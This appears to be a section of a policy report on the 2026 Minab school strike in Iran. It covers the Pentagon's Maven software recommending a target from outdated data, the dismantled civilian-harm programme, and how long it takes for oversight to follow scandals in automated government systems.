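US forces planned strikes with the Maven Smart System, software that grew out of a Pentagon project founded in 2017. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir took over the main industry role, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a Palantir conference in March that Maven had combined radar, satellite, drone and communications data into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified the unit best placed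 to hit each target and suggested how to attack, as the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports.

The error seems to have started with US databases that still listed the site as an Iranian naval facility after it had become a school. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised by The Decoder, an intelligence analyst wrote a note in 2019 about changes there, but it never reached the commanders because the systems involved did not share information. The school had its own website, and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance.

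Officials' accounts changed. In March President Trump suggested that Iran might have fired the missile, which appeared to be a Tomahawk. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that Iran has no Tomahawks. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, told a House committee that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. In June Trump said that "nobody did that on purpose", according to *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026). The Pentagon has given no public account of what the software did.

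The press has relied on unnamed people with knowledge of the inquiry. The New York Times reported a preliminary finding that officers had created the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. According to Futurism, officials told the Times that it was "human error" regardless of what the inquiry found about AI. Semafor reported much the same view in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

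In Bloomberg's later account, as summarized in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), the software played a larger part. Maven took in the old label and recommended the site for attack on the first day. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Target-list work that had once taken hours now took minutes.

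These accounts are compatible. People left a wrong record in a database, software put it on a list, and other people approved the list. Ben Green's criticism of human oversight applies here, because almost any failure in which somebody clicks "approve" can be called "human error", and that doesn't explain why the person had so little chance of noticing the mistake.

Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). That doesn't settle whether the design was safe, because Maven could have worked as Palantir designed it and still passed on the wrong label.

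Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. It is plausible that he did not know, since the company could not see the military's prompts. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, an early analysis, concluded that a chatbot had apparently not been decisive in choosing the target.

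In March, the Pentagon opened an investigation into the school strike in Iran. More than 120 House Democrats asked that month whether AI had identified the school as a target, and 46 Democratic senators had already sent a similar request, according to Air Force Times. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that lawmakers demanded the findings again in July. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold the report until after the November elections, a plan also covered in Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). The Pentagon had not released the report by 26 November, according to Newsweek.

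The UN mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike, that it had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that the attack was a war crime. The mission had no access to American records, and the US government did not answer its letters, so it could establish much more about what happened to the school than about what happened inside Maven.

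### A safeguard that did not last

The Pentagon already had a programme meant to prevent such strikes, also created in response to public failures. After years of civilian deaths in Iraq, Afghanistan and elsewhere, the Pentagon adopted a plan in August 2022 with 133 actions to reduce civilian harm. Specialists joined the regional commands, where they studied civilian life around possible targets and sometimes argued against a strike. Congress wrote parts of the programme into law, including a centre for training and research.

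DoD OIG (2026) found that by February 2025 the US Department of Defense had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives and partly completed the other four. Senior officials then proposed major changes. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had announced no decision on them by April 2026, but parts of the department acted as if he had. They stopped funding a shared database, stopped holding steering committee meetings, and lost or reassigned many of the specialists. None of the plan's objectives was fully met by its September 2025 deadline.

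Commanders had objected to cutting the civilian-protection program. ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) describes a poll in early 2025 in which Hegseth offered them a 65% cut in staff, a small office in Washington, or abolition. Nine chose the smallest cut and two asked to keep everything. Central Command warned that cuts would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification". It had 16 specialists and said it needed at least nine, but it had only one when the war began.

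According to Bloomberg's sources, civilian-harm specialists did not assess the Minab site before the strike. It is less certain that a full team would have caught the error. Maven reportedly suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, so 16 people working 12-hour shifts could have spent about 11 minutes on each, and one person about 43 seconds. But the site had been in the database for years, so a full team could have checked it long before the war, when there was time to compare old and new satellite images.

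The inspector general recommended a plan to make sure the department complies with the law on civilian harm. The Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, did not agree that a plan was necessary, and the recommendation was unresolved when the report came out in May. Ten Democratic lawmakers cited the report in a letter to Hegseth, according to ProPublica. Colby had proposed restarting the programme with 70 full-time staff, about 35% of its former size. The Intercept (2026) reported in July that the department was developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments of civilian harm. If the assistant draws on the same databases as Maven, it could make the same mistakes.

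### Comparing the lags

| Case | Use began | First known warning | Public exposure | Lasting new check | Warning to exposure | Exposure to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US domestic intelligence files | 1967 | 1966 | January 1970 | December 1974 (Privacy Act) | About 3½ years | 4 years 11 months |
| Dutch childcare benefits | 2013 | March 2017 | September 2018 | December 2022 (register) | 1½ years | 4 years 3 months |
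| Robodebt | July 2015 | Late 2014 | December 2016 | October 2024 (tribunal) | About 2 years | 7 years 10 months |
| Maven and Minab | 2017 | 2019 | February 2026 | None yet | About 7 years | More than 9 months so far |
| Canadian visa sorting | 2018 | September 2018 | No major scandal | April 2019 (directive) | – | – |

The dates depend on some choices. The 1966 warning was about government databases in general, and the 2019 note was about one building, not Maven. Dating the Dutch response from the government's resignation shortens the last interval to two years and four months. Robodebt's averaging ended just under three years after it was exposed.

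In the three older scandals, more time passed between exposure and a lasting check than between the first warning and exposure. Earlier discovery would have helped the victims, but most of the delay would have remained. A four-year lag matters more now than in 1970. By the earlier formula, if the number of AI uses doubles every year, oversight with that lag covers only about 6% of them.

Elections and changes of leadership also affected the timing. The Privacy Act followed Nixon's resignation, and Australia's Royal Commission followed a change of government. Politicians have more reason to investigate a scheme their opponents ran. Forethought similarly expects more oversight in the United States when the president's opponents control Congress. A scandal that embarrasses both main parties may therefore lead to less reform than one that embarrasses only the party that just lost.

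### How far famous failures can settle the question

These cases are famous because journalists, lawyers or investigators uncovered them, which makes them a biased sample. Suppose 100 government systems harm people. Ten become scandals, and six of those lead to new checks. Agencies quietly fix another 30 after an internal warning or an audit. Someone who studied only the scandals would report that 60% of them led to new checks, but would miss the 30 quiet fixes.

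A less famous scandal may change little outside the agency responsible. Between 2013 and 2015, a computer system at Michigan's unemployment agency wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud. When the state reviewed 22,427 accusations that the system had made without human involvement, it found that 93% were wrong. The victims eventually got refunds and a US$20 million settlement, but Congress passed no law on automated benefit decisions.

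The claim that oversight grows mainly after scandal is about the causes of oversight, so a researcher should test it by listing oversight measures and looking for the cause of each, instead of starting with scandals. At least for AI, "mainly" is too strong, because several of the measures described earlier had no obvious scandal behind them. President Trump ordered the first US inventories in 2020 to encourage trustworthy adoption, GAO wrote its audit framework in 2021 as preparation, and Spain created its AI agency ahead of the EU AI Act.

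Scandals may matter more for binding rules than for policies that the executive can change on its own. The surveillance court, which can refuse a wiretap, and the Privacy Act, which lets people sue, both followed scandals. By contrast, a cabinet committee can rewrite Canada's directive, and OMB can replace its own memos. The EU AI Act is a large exception because it is binding law that no single failure produced. Lawmakers have already postponed much of it, however.

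A law doesn't guarantee that oversight will last either. Congress required a civilian-protection centre by statute, but the Pentagon still let much of the centre's staff go. A study that counted new laws two years after each scandal would have recorded the centre as a success in 2024. Researchers should also track staffing, funding and completed reviews five and ten years later.

A better design would have an audit office list every serious internal warning about an automated system in a given year, including those that never became public, and follow each one for a decade. Comparing similar warnings that did and didn't reach the press would show how much difference press coverage makes. The list would include Palmen's memo and the 2014 Robodebt advice, along with many warnings that managers took seriously and nobody outside heard about.
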